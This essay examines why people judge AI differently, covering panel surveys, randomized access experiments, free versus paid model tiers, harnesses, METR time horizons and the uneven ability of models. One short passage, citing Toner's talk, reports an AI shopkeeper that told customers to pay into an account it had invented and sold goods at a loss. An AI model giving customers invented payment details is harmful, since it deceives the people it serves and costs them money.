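In 2022, before any of them could have used ChatGPT, the people who would later use it were already 26.4 points more likely to see mainly benefits than those who would not. Two years later the gap was still 26.4 points, because the share who saw mainly benefits had fallen by 5.8 points in both groups. Someone who surveyed them only in 2024 might have credited ChatGPT with the whole gap. The exact match is partly luck, since with samples of this size chance could hide a real change in the gap of about 3.5 points in either direction. Even so, most of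 the gap must come from something other than using ChatGPT.

Isaksen and colleagues conclude that using ChatGPT reduced uncertainty and lessened the general decline in optimism. Among people who were unsure in 2022, 29% of those who later used ChatGPT had come to see mainly benefits by 2024, compared with 14% of non-users. After adjustment for age, sex, education and diabetes, the odds of moving to "benefits" rather than staying unsure were 3.2 times as high for users. Among people who already saw mainly benefits in 2022, 71% of users still did in 2024, compared with 52% of non-users.

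Both sets of numbers are correct. Far more of the later users saw mainly benefits at the start, so more of them could move away from that view. Of the 735 who started with that view, 215 had dropped it by 2024, while 146 other users had adopted it. The number of users who saw mainly benefits therefore fell by 69, or 5.8% of all 1,195 users. Among the 4,704 non-users it fell by 271, also 5.8%.

The difference among unsure people could be a selection effect. Among people who answered "don't know" in 2022, those who like new technology were probably more likely both to try ChatGPT and to answer "benefits" next time. Isaksen and colleagues couldn't adjust for attitudes to new technology, and they acknowledge that other influences, such as news reports or other AI tools, might have biased their results. Education mattered even more than ChatGPT use. Unsure people with more than 15 years of education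 had eight times the odds of moving to "benefits" compared with those with less than ten. A modest effect of using ChatGPT is still plausible, but the evidence is stronger for the gap that existed before ChatGPT.

The participants were 65 years old on average, about half had diabetes, and the question covered only healthcare. Of the users, 13% said they used ChatGPT often. Their answers are weak evidence about whether working with AI agents all day changes a programmer's beliefs.

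A panel with more frequent surveys could show whether trust rises before or after use does. *Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage* (Faller, Henestrosa and colleagues) describes one in which a German research institute surveyed Americans six times, at two-month intervals, between September 2024 and July 2025. Data collection is complete, but several analyses are still in progress, so there is no effect to report yet.

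The panel's results also won't apply to people who have firmly decided against AI, or to those who lost interest in the study along the way. Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien's *AI Trends_Wave6*, the questionnaire for the last survey, excluded anyone who neither used AI nor was open to using it in the coming months. It went only to people who had completed the previous five surveys.

Following people over time can also reveal changes that fit neither side of the argument. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) surveyed 114 people twice, more than a year apart. By their own account, they became more dependent on AI, while their positive and negative attitudes towards it both weakened. The study didn't compare them with people who didn't use AI, so the cause is uncertain. But if people stop having strong feelings about a tool once it becomes routine, a survey that measures only whether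 they are reassured or alarmed will miss that change.

### Experiments that give people access to AI

If researchers choose at random who gets to use AI, people's earlier beliefs can't affect which group they are in. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from using AI.

Noy and Zhang (2023) gave writing tasks to 453 college-educated professionals and introduced a random half of them to ChatGPT. On average, ChatGPT cut the time they took by 40% and raised the quality of their work by 18%. Their concern and excitement about AI both rose temporarily. Two weeks later, people in the ChatGPT group were twice as likely as the others to say they used it in their real job, and after two months they were still 1.6 times as likely. Trying AI can therefore lead people to keep using it without making them less worried.

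Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) ran an online experiment with 1,041 working-age adults in Britain. Direct exposure to generative AI made participants' attitudes to it more positive and didn't increase how at risk from it they felt. But they also became more supportive of progressive social policy and placed themselves further to the left. Haslberger and colleagues interpret this as concern for society outweighing self-interest. Participants apparently wanted more protection for people AI might harm, which fits opinion polls showing that people worry more about society than about themselves.

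Beliefs can also affect use, and use can affect beliefs, within the same experiment. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and choose whether to discuss it with an AI or a human. They then assigned partners at random, regardless of that choice, for a five-minute text conversation. After exclusions, the sample included 529 people who talked to an AI (GPT-4o or Claude Opus 4.6) and 415 who talked to a human.

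People's existing beliefs predicted whether they chose to talk to a human or an AI. Those who expected more emotional support from a human tended to choose the human, and those who expected the human to be more judgmental tended to choose the AI. Only people who had wanted the AI rated it above a human partner. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, including those who had asked for a human. So people who take up AI voluntarily may report better experiences than reluctant users would, but reluctant users may still become more willing to use it once they try it.

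In a 28-day study that Shi and colleagues ran with OpenAI, 981 people talked with an AI every day. Their preferences shifted towards AI and away from humans only when the conversations were personal.

Repeated use may also change beliefs about ability. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people in every experimental group rated a chatbot as more competent and more useful over successive sessions. Since all of them were using a chatbot, the increase could come from learning what to ask, growing attached to the chatbot or having seen it succeed. Participants also reported feeling closer to the chatbot, which makes attachment a plausible explanation. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) similarly found that attachment to AI rose 33 points more among active users than in a group whose use stayed at its baseline level, while satisfaction rose only 11 points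 more.

These experiments are good evidence that contact with AI can change people's attitudes, often in AI's favour. They are much weaker evidence about the gaps in opinion polls, which compare people who have used AI for months or years with people who haven't used it. Their main results also concern feelings, preferences and views about work. Someone who decides a chatbot is a good listener may not have changed their mind about whether AI could run a company or help someone build a weapon.

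### Knowing about AI and using it

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found that people with lower AI literacy, or knowledge of what AI is and how it works, were more receptive to using it. Tully and colleagues suggest this is because people who know less about AI are more likely to see it as magical.

If that holds generally, the people who choose to use AI could include many enthusiasts who know little about the technology. In the Danish results, ChatGPT users had more schooling than non-users, but this doesn't contradict the idea, because a lawyer can spend 18 years in education without learning how a language model works.

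People learn different things from using AI than from reading about it. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes every day learns which requests tend to go well but may not know that it can invent a source, while a person who has read about how companies train these models may know this without ever having used one. The finding about literacy therefore doesn't show that experience puts people off AI, and it is compatible with experiments in which contact with AI made people more favourable towards it.

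Researchers don't always measure knowledge of AI separately from experience with it. Baumann and colleagues asked people in their first survey to rate their own understanding of terms such as "neural networks", which measures confidence as well as knowledge. The six-survey American panel has separate questions about knowledge, but its question about experience combines use with understanding. To report "strong experience", people have to say that they use AI often and have a solid understanding of its features, so someone who uses it every day without understanding it has no accurate answer to choose.

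## Which model people have used: free tiers, old versions and weak settings

A person can use AI every day without ever having used a frontier model. In April 2026 Karpathy argued on X that this explains much of the disagreement about AI. Many people, he wrote, had tried the free version of ChatGPT in the past year and let it shape their views too much. They laughed at its invented facts and at videos of its voice mode failing simple questions, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash. Karpathy thought people could learn little about the best agents of 2026 from those old or weak models. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* gives GPT-5.4 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.6, running in the programming harnesses Codex or Claude Code, as examples of those agents.

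Paying for the best model wouldn't be enough to close the gap, because Karpathy also thought that recent progress was concentrated in programming, mathematics and research. One reason is that companies train models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. This works well when a computer can check the result, for example by running a program against a set of tests, but nobody has an equally clear test for a good essay or good advice. The other reason, Karpathy said, is that technical work is worth more to business customers, so companies assign more of their staff to improving models at it.

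Karpathy's claim is about both the product and the work it is used for. Someone who upgrades to a $200 plan but keeps asking for travel tips may notice little of what AI can do, as may someone who programs with a weak free chatbot. He says the people who use the best agents for technical work every day take AI's abilities most seriously, including its ability to break into computer systems.

Karpathy was describing posts he had seen, not survey results. People who pay $200 a month for AI probably expected a lot from it beforehand, which could explain some of their enthusiasm. His claim about products is easier to check, because companies publish which models their customers get.

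### A voice mode two years out of date

Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, responded to Karpathy by pointing out that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than the text version, though people expect that an AI they can talk to "should be the smartest AI". Many users could have checked the model's age themselves by asking how recent its knowledge was. The voice mode would answer "April 2024", two years earlier.

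A model's description of itself can be wrong, but OpenAI's own description supports Willison. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s voice mode just got a major upgrade* reports that voice ran on GPT-4o for subscribers and on the smaller GPT-4o mini for free users, when typed questions could go to GPT-5.1. Even paying customers got an older model when they switched from typing to talking, though the app and the product name stayed the same.

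OpenAI replaced the voice model in July 2026. *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes a model that handles the conversation and passes harder questions to a stronger model in the background, initially GPT-5.5. Free users got a smaller version, GPT-Live-1 mini. More than 150 million people a week were then using voice or dictation, so many of them had presumably been judging AI by a model from 2024.

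By November, nearly everyone who used voice in ChatGPT was using GPT-Live, according to OpenAI figures reported in *OpenAI is sunsetting ChatGPT Advanced and Standard voice next month* (McNeal, 2026). OpenAI plans to retire the Advanced and Standard modes on December 11, but Advanced will still handle live video and screen sharing until GPT-Live can. So someone who points a phone camera at a broken appliance and asks for help may still be talking to the old system. For most other voice users, Karpathy's example went out of date within three months, though videos of the older voice mode failing can still circulate.

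### What people pay for and what they switch on

About 3% of American households were paying for AI in February 2026, according to Bank of America Institute figures in Michigan Public's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026). That was about 10% more households than a year earlier, which puts the earlier share at about 2.7%. But in a Quinnipiac University poll released in March, 51% of Americans said they use AI to research things they are curious about.

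The 3% comes from the transactions of the bank's own customers. It leaves out people whose employer or university pays, and it may miss some subscriptions bought through a phone's app store, which could be hard to identify in bank records. OpenAI's customer numbers also suggest that few people pay. Michigan Public reports that OpenAI has about 50 million subscribers, and OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) says that 1 billion people use ChatGPT every week. The two figures come from different months, but they imply about one subscriber for every 20 weekly users.

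Paid access is much more common at work. In March 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, surveyed 2,021 American adults with the polling company Ipsos. *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) reports that half of employed people who had used AI in the past week used it at least as much for work as for personal tasks. The share was 38% among people on free plans, 58% among those who paid for their own subscription and 76% among those whose employer provided one.

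These percentages describe how people on each plan use AI, but they also limit how many people could be on each plan. If every employed user was on one of those three kinds of plan, the shares can average out to one half only if between 40% and 68% of them were on a free plan. The share would be 40% if all the others paid for themselves, and 68% if employers paid for all of them. Rounding and sampling error widen the range. Still, roughly a third or more of employed users probably had a paid plan, so the household figure considerably understates how many people have used a paid product.

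Employers don't necessarily subscribe to the best product either. Microsoft Copilot was the most used paid AI product in the survey. Epoch AI suggests that this is because companies get it bundled with the Microsoft 365 office suite, so some of these users may never have chosen an AI product.

Many subscribers also didn't use the stronger models they were paying for. In August 2025 Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the share of Plus subscribers who used a reasoning model each day had risen from 7% to 24%, and the share of free users from under 1% to 7% (quoted in Willison, 2025). Reasoning models work through a problem step by step before answering. Willison took the figures from before the increase to mean that very few people had used ChatGPT's model menu to switch from GPT-4o to something better.

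Automatic switching had meant that free users didn't have to choose a model for some questions, but OpenAI later removed it. In a notice of December 11, 2025, quoted by Gizmodo, OpenAI said that free users would get GPT-5.2 Instant, a model for quick answers, unless they selected "Thinking" from a menu. Altman's 7% may therefore be too high for free users in the months that followed.

By August 2026, users' experience no longer differed mainly by model. OpenAI said one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave Plus and Pro subscribers both quick answers and deeper reasoning, with a slider to choose how much reasoning went into each answer. Two subscribers paying the same price for the same model can therefore see different levels of ability if only one of them has moved the slider.

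### What a free account contains late in 2026

In spring 2026, ChatGPT switched free users to a weaker model after ten messages in five hours, according to Michigan Public. Since August, free text chats have been unlimited apart from safeguards against abuse. OpenAI says free users can also search the web, analyse data, upload files and create images.

The default model has changed several times as well.

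| 2026 | Free ChatGPT accounts, default in chat | Newest main model in chat on paid plans |
|---|---|---|
| May | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.5 |
| July | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| August | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol, updated for chat |
| October | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol |
| November | GPT-6 Luna, with no change announced | GPT-6.2 Sol |

The May change replaced GPT-5.3 Instant, as NDTV reported. A person who tried free ChatGPT in April and again in late October therefore used models three replacements apart. OpenAI's own help page about the free tier still lists GPT-5.6 Luna, although, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), GPT-6 Luna would start reaching free accounts on October 8.

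Free models have clearly improved, but whether they are catching up with paid ones depends on the test. In August OpenAI measured factual errors on financial, medical and legal questions. Compared with GPT-5.5 Instant, the old free model, responses with at least one error were about 62% less common with Luna, the new free model, and 68% less common with Sol, the paid one. On this test, free users got most of the improvement.

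Clubic's *GPT‑6 pour tous* reports that in OpenAI's internal test of web search, the paid model scored about a dozen points higher than the free one in both the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 generations. Moving from one generation to the next added only 1.5 to 2.4 points, so a free user who wants better web searches would gain much more by subscribing than by waiting for GPT-6.

Both results come from OpenAI, which sells the subscriptions, and The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* noted that nobody had independently verified the figures for factual errors. The Decoder also objected that the new free tier's "Think" button gives Luna more time but doesn't switch to a stronger model, so free users no longer get OpenAI's frontier reasoning. OpenAI replied that it was wrong to describe free users as restricted to a weaker experience, since Luna was better than the model it replaced. OpenAI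 is comparing Luna with the previous free model, but for someone using a free account to judge how good AI has become, the relevant comparison is The Decoder's, with what subscribers get today.

The gap between free and paid accounts probably widened in November. Exame's *ChatGPT fica melhor em ler fotos e comparar preços com GPT-6.2 Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol went to subscribers' everyday chats on November 23, and the announcement didn't mention free accounts. In OpenAI's own tests, the new model scored 71.7% on understanding images, up from 47.4% for GPT-6, and followed especially difficult instructions 78.1% of the time, up from 62.5%.

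Reading a product label in a photo is an everyday use rather than a technical one like programming or mathematics. These gains, like the fall in factual errors, suggest that everyday uses have improved more since April than people would expect from Karpathy's argument. His claim that technical work has improved fastest could still be true, because none of these tests compares technical work with everyday uses.

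Google has also reduced what people get without paying. Its *Changes to Gemini model access and limits* lists three kinds of model in the Gemini app: Flash-Lite, Flash and Pro. Under a change that began on October 9, 2026, people without a subscription get only Flash-Lite.

The difference is larger for agents. Since late September, OpenAI has been introducing "dots", agents that run on GPT-6 Astra and keep working between conversations, but only on its more expensive plans. Its fastest version of Astra requires a plan that costs $500 a month. Free users do have some access to agents. TechRepublic's *What Is Free on ChatGPT in 2026?* (2026) says that the free plan in August included limited use of Codex and of ChatGPT Work, a separate part of ChatGPT for longer tasks.

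Free users can also miss a better model because it isn't where they would look for it. Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026) reports that in July free users could use GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle of three new models, but only in Work and Codex. They still got the older default in the ordinary chat box.

### How quickly a judgement ages

A person's impression of AI can be accurate when they form it and badly out of date a year later. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, has a measure called the time horizon that offers one way to estimate how outdated the impression is. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's tasks are mostly in software, so the measure is weak evidence of how well models give recipes or travel advice.

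If the time horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in *t* months. With a doubling every four months, it grows by a factor of 8 in a year (2^(12/4)) and about 23 in 18 months (2^(18/4)). Suppose someone tests an agent that can complete one-hour tasks half the time. A year later, the best agents would do as well on tasks that take a person a full working day. Six months after that, they would do as well on tasks that take nearly three working days.

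The rate is uncertain, and small differences compound quickly. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute later estimated 4.2 months, using a stricter version of the measure that requires an 80% success rate.

| Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 17-fold | 71-fold |
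| 4 months | 8-fold | 23-fold |
| 196 days | 3.6-fold | 7-fold |

METR has also warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so it is hard to tell whether the best models of autumn 2026 are still on the same trend. But even the slowest rate in the table gives a sevenfold increase in 18 months, so a person who last used an agent in spring 2025 has poor evidence about whether agents can do a long programming job today.

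Someone who tried an AI tool last week may still have used an old model, so the age of the model matters as well as the date of the test. For example, the ChatGPT voice mode that people used in April 2026 was about two years behind. If time horizons double every four months, two years corresponds to a 64-fold difference. This number only gives a sense of scale, because METR doesn't measure conversational voice models.

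These factors don't apply to everything AI does. Being able to complete tasks eight times as long doesn't make a model's answers eight times better, and a model that completes a task half the time isn't reliable at it. On OpenAI's web-search test, a new generation of models scored less than three points higher than the last. Someone who decided a year ago that chatbots give decent summaries but sometimes get a detail wrong may still be mostly right.

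### The same model in two harnesses

Even people who choose the newest model may see only part of what it can do. In September 2026, for example, GPT-6 Astra's best score on ARC Prize's unfamiliar games was 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the one that preserved its reasoning.

The two scores used different effort settings, which could explain part of that gap. But changing the setting within the standard harness moved the score by only about 8 points, while changing the harness at a fixed setting moved it by about 45.

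It makes sense to give models from different companies the same harness when ranking them. But the 99.9% is better evidence of whether Astra can solve the games at all, because a low score in one harness doesn't cancel a high score in another. The harness also matters more for a game that takes hundreds of moves, where the model has to remember what it has learned, than for a question about the capital of Peru.

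Most people change harness without thinking of it that way. If they paste part of a program into a chat window and ask why it fails, the model has to answer without seeing the rest. In Codex, it can open the other files, run the program, read the error message and try again. Even if a wrong answer fairly reflects how the model performs in the chat window, it may be a poor guide to what the same model would do with the whole program.

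ChatGPT can offer different versions of a model under the same name. In August 2026, OpenAI adjusted GPT-5.6 Sol for everyday conversation but left the version in Work and Codex unchanged. A subscriber who then tried Sol in the chat tab and a programmer who tried it in Codex were using different versions in different harnesses, so they could have disagreed about how good Sol was and both been right.

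### When "try the newest model" is a fair reply

Sceptics have good reason to be wary of this line of argument. If someone blames every failure on an old model, a weak setting or a poor harness, but counts every success, no result could show that AI is worse than they think. There is always a newer model or a more expensive plan to try, and the person asking for another test usually doesn't pay for it.

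Replying that someone should try a newer system is fair when that system exists and the person recommending it says beforehand what it should be able to do. For example, they could name a programming job, a model, a harness and a setting, and predict at least seven successes in ten attempts. If it succeeds only twice, they should lower their opinion of that system. If they say instead that next year's model will manage it, they are forecasting rather than describing what AI can do now, and they should consider whether they said the same about last year's model.

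Failures of old or free models are still some evidence about the best current model. Suppose a person thinks it 50% likely that the best model is good at a certain task. They expect the free model to fail 70% of the time if the best model is good at the task, and 80% of the time if it isn't. After seeing the free model fail, they should lower their probability that the best model is good to 0.35 ÷ (0.35 + 0.40), or about 47%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a free model's failure should usually change a person's opinion of the best model only slightly.

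A success on a free model is much more informative about better models than a failure is. If Luna can reliably translate a letter, Sol almost certainly can too, since OpenAI built Sol to be the stronger model. But a success on Sol doesn't show that Luna can do the same task, so subscribers can overestimate free models as easily as non-subscribers can underestimate paid ones. Jim Arnold, a ChatGPT subscriber who uses it as a Spanish tutor, told Michigan Public's reporter that he had never tried the free version, so his experience gives him little basis for telling a friend what to expect from it.

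For many questions, the free tier is the right one to test. A doctor who wants to know what patients read before an appointment, or a teacher who wants to know what help pupils get with homework, would learn little from testing a $500 plan. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, expects that subscribers will always be a minority of its users. Kirby Plessas, who spends $40 a month on ChatGPT and Gemini, thinks free AI is good enough for most people.

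The best available system matters more when a few users could have a large effect. Even if most people use a model that can't help someone break into a company's network, an attacker can subscribe to a more capable one. Testing a free account therefore can't settle whether AI can help with such an attack. But a school can't find out what its pupils are using by testing the most expensive agent.

Either way, the test has to be recent. In spring 2026, free ChatGPT switched people to a weaker model after ten messages, and OpenAI has since replaced its default model more than once. A study from that spring may be good evidence about what most people encountered then, but free users in November are using a different product.

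## Which tasks people try, and why uneven ability misleads them

Two people can use the same model at the same setting on the same day and honestly report very different success rates, because they give it different work. Suppose a model succeeds at 95% of one kind of task, such as rewriting emails, and at 20% of another, such as untangling a company's accounts. Someone who gives it nine tasks of the first kind for every one of the second will see it succeed 87.5% of the time (0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 20%). Someone with the reverse mix will see it succeed 27.5% of the time.

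Now suppose a new version raises the success rate on accounts from 20% to 60% and leaves the emails as they were.

| Share of tasks that are emails | Success rate, old version | Success rate, new version |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87.5% | 91.5% |
| 50% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| 10% | 27.5% | 63.5% |

The first person gains four points and might not notice, while the second gains 36. If progress is fastest in technical work, as Karpathy argued, people who use AI for other things could miss most of the improvement.

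Both people have counted correctly, and more practice wouldn't make them agree. A thousand more emails would give the first person a more precise estimate of their own success rate but no information about accounts. In ten tasks, that person has a 35% chance (0.9^10) of getting only emails. People also change their own mix of tasks. If someone starts with equal numbers of both tasks, then gives up on accounts until they make up a fifth of the work, the old version's success rate will rise from 57.5% to 80% even though the model hasn't improved.

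*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes a pattern that users often meet, in which a model answers one question correctly and then gives a confident wrong answer to another that looks much the same. Uneven ability would be a much smaller problem if users could tell beforehand which questions the model would get wrong.

Two users of the same tool can also get different results because one is more skilled. *Who the Agent Rewards*, an online guide to research on AI at work, describes a June 2026 Anthropic study of about 235,000 people who used coding agents. Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for people with at least intermediate expertise. Novices may have asked for different things, so skill may not explain the whole difference.

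### The experiment with consultants

The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023), which reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The experiment used GPT-4, the most capable model available in the spring of 2023, so its results are weak evidence of what AI can do now. But they still show how uneven ability can mislead skilled people doing familiar work.

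Every consultant first did a task without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work with no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. Of the consultants, 385 worked on 18 tasks that involved developing a new product, including coming up with ideas, analysing them and writing persuasively. The other 373 worked on a brand strategy case in which they had to reconcile a spreadsheet with clues in interview notes. The figures below come from the version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* published in *Organization Science* in March 2026.

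| Result | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompt introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product tasks: average quality score | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Product tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Product tasks: average time | 84 minutes | 61 minutes | 65 minutes |
| Brand case: correct answers | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand case: average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Brand case: average coherence score | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

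On the product tasks, AI helped people work faster and better. On the brand case, consultants with AI were about 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) explains that GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly but missed a crucial point in the interview notes, and that consultants tended to trust its analysis.

The last two rows matter most for what people learn from experience. The group with the fewest correct answers was also the fastest and produced the most coherent work. A consultant in that group could have concluded that AI had helped, since a quick, well-argued recommendation gives no sign that it is wrong. The two-user example above assumes that people know which attempts succeeded, but in a case like this many wouldn't.

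The two AI groups differed by 11 points. With about 120 people in each group, chance alone could produce a gap of up to 12 points, so the result doesn't show that the prompt introduction made things worse.

The experiment also doesn't show how much consulting work was beyond GPT-4. The firm picked the brand case because GPT-4 got it wrong. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who helped run the experiment, wrote in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, that such a case was hard to find. Dell'Acqua and colleagues define the frontier by whether AI helps or harms the person using it. By that definition, a task could move inside the frontier if people checked the model's answers more carefully, even if the model stayed the same.

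Some of the experiment's figures have changed since 2023. *Who the Agent Rewards* repeats the still common claim that AI improved the work of below-average consultants by 43% and that of the others by 17%. The published version puts the gains at 31% for the bottom half and 11% for the top half, according to Harvard Business School.

Later experiments have found similar benefits. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that AI often made people faster and better at complex tasks, especially those who performed poorly without it. A task's ambiguity mattered more than its complexity. People gained most consistently on structured tasks, while on ambiguous ones the results depended on their skill with AI and how they used it. In one trial the results differed between two AI models, and the review suggests that each model may have had its own frontier. If so, people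 who compare their experiences with "AI" may be describing different strengths and weaknesses.

### Why ability is uneven

One possible cause of this unevenness is the training discussed earlier, which rewards results a computer can check. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (2026), Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest that such training may make models more uneven by pushing them towards specific goals, and that more varied data earlier in training might make them less so. They offer both as possibilities to test.

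Training data also cover some tasks better than others. *Jagged Intelligence*, a set of notes on Karpathy's views, gives his example of chess. GPT-4 played much better than GPT-3.5, and Karpathy said this was largely because someone at OpenAI had added a lot of chess data, though it looked like a benefit of a bigger model. A user who saw the improvement and expected an equal one in bridge, for example, would not have known how much it depended on the added data.

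*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) may show the same cause affecting research tasks. Agents had an hour and a single graphics processor to reproduce the findings of a published paper, and every agent did worse on more recent papers. The researchers suspect this is partly because the training data contain less about recent papers. But those papers also tend to need more computing power, which makes them harder to reproduce within these limits, so the result can't distinguish between the two explanations.

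A third cause is how models receive text. Software first splits a sentence into tokens, which are often whole words or parts of words, and gives the model a number for each one. "Strawberry" might arrive as two or three tokens, so the model can't count the r's directly. It has to have learned how each token is spelled. That made counting letters hard for models that could explain a poem. It became much easier once models could spell a word out one letter at a time, or run a short program, before answering.

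Memory is a fourth weakness. In *The Shape of AI* (One Useful Thing, December 2025), Mollick points out that language models don't permanently learn from new tasks as people do. A human assistant who gets an invoice wrong on Monday can remember the correction on Friday, but a chatbot may need to be given it again, even if it does everything else well.

More computation doesn't always smooth out these differences. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists studies in which larger models did worse on certain tests, accuracy fell as models took more reasoning steps, and performance collapsed once problems became complex enough. A bigger model or a higher reasoning setting is usually worth trying, but it can give worse results on a particular task.

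### Weaknesses that newer models have overcome

The consultant study cites basic mathematics as a task that seems easy for a machine but was hard for some language models. By December 2025, Mollick was describing AI as good at very hard mathematics. He told Sana Labs that reasoning models, beginning with o1-preview, turned out to be good at tasks AI had been bad at, though AI usually just improves at everything. He said long fiction was still a weakness because the models write in clichés, struggle with plot and don't let anything bad happen.

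Text in images is another example. Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro could draw a whiteboard covered in readable text without major misspellings. This also improved presentations, since a Google product could now draw each slide as an image, while other AI tools had to build slides by writing code. The models had been able to summarise a book for more than a year, but their difficulty with making slides had limited the presentations they could produce.

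Mollick compares such obstacles to what the historian Thomas Hughes called a "reverse salient", the one problem that holds back a whole system. Fixing that problem can make a large difference. Suppose a job has ten steps that must all succeed, and a model gets each of nine steps right 99% of the time but the tenth only 20% of the time. It will complete the job on about 18% of attempts. If developers raise the tenth step to 99%, it will complete the job on about 90% of attempts. Someone who tried the job before the fix would have been right not to trust the model with it, but wrong to think the model was far from being able to do it.

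Other weaknesses were still easy to find in 2025. Toner's talk that October, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, describes an AI that ran a small shop for Anthropic's staff. It sometimes told customers to send money to an account it had made up, and it sold metal cubes at a loss because it hadn't looked up what they cost. An employee who knew the AI only as a shopkeeper would have had a low opinion of it.

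### What people ask chatbots to do

Most people use chatbots for a fairly narrow range of tasks. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. Harvard Business School says the sample included about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. AI models sorted the messages by topic, so no researcher saw what people had written.

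*What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a summary from the United Nations University, reports that practical guidance, which includes advice, ideas and tutoring, accounted for about 29% of use. Seeking information grew from 14% to 24%. Writing fell from 36% to 24% but still made up 40% of messages about work. Programming was only about 4% of all messages.

A typical ChatGPT user was therefore trying the tasks where success is hardest to check. A programmer can run a program to see whether it works, but someone who asks how to handle a difficult landlord may never find out whether the advice was good, and may judge it by how sensible it sounded. Chatbots can be very useful for this kind of advice, but a year of asking such questions gives a person little evidence about whether an agent can find a fault in a large program.

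The growth in information-seeking also changed which failures people could notice, regardless of any changes in the models. People who edit an email with a chatbot can usually see whether they like the result, but when they ask for a fact, they often can't tell whether it is right without looking it up.

These figures are shares of messages, not of people, so some users could have spent much of their time programming. They cover only ChatGPT, so they leave out anyone who wrote code with Claude. The sample ends in June 2025, so it doesn't show how people use the agents of 2026.

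### Whether the unevenness is shrinking

In January 2026, Morris and colleagues proposed a standard way to measure uneven ability, which the field had lacked. Because people are uneven too, they call a model jagged only if its strengths and weaknesses differ from the usual human pattern. A model that beat people by the same margin at everything would not be jagged at all.

For each task, they take the model's score, subtract the human average and divide by the standard deviation of human scores, which measures how widely people's scores vary. The result, *z*, says how far above or below people the model is, and they cap it (at 3 in either direction, for example) so that one extreme score doesn't dominate. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the model's *z* values across all tasks:

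J = √[ (1/N) × Σ(zᵢ − z̄)² ]

Here N is the number of tasks and z̄ is the average of the *z* values. With only two tasks, J is half the distance between their *z* values. Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and the ARC-AGI-1 set of visual puzzles.

| Model | Mathematics (z) | Visual puzzles (z) | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
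| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

By this measure Gemini became smoother, because it improved more at the puzzles, its weaker task. But Morris and colleagues present this as a worked example, and two tasks are far too few to show whether its abilities became more even overall. Its mathematics score also had almost no room to rise, because AIME has 15 questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro already averaged 13.2. When a model is near the top of the mathematics test, almost any progress on the puzzles will look like smoothing, even if its mathematical ability is improving faster.

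A much larger study offers better evidence that progress is broad. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers of AI's performance on over 6,000 text-based tasks from American jobs. They found little evidence that AI improves in sudden jumps on a few tasks rather than gradually on many. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, success rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If recent trends continue, they expect models to complete most text-based tasks to a minimally sufficient standard 88 to 97% of the time by 2030.

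Broad progress helps anyone judging AI from a few tasks, but it doesn't make ability even. If a model improves by ten points at everything, the gaps between its scores on different tasks stay the same. Mertens and colleagues also chose tasks that a language model could plausibly do with text alone, which leaves out some of the tasks where the gaps are widest, such as running a shop.

The writer Tomas Pueyo has argued that the gaps in AI's ability will soon stop mattering. He reasons that human ability is mostly fixed while AI's is growing fast, so AI will eventually do better than any person even at the tasks it is relatively bad at. Mollick replies that some weaknesses are barely shrinking. He cites an attempt to map AI's abilities that found rapid improvement in reading, mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, but very little in memory.

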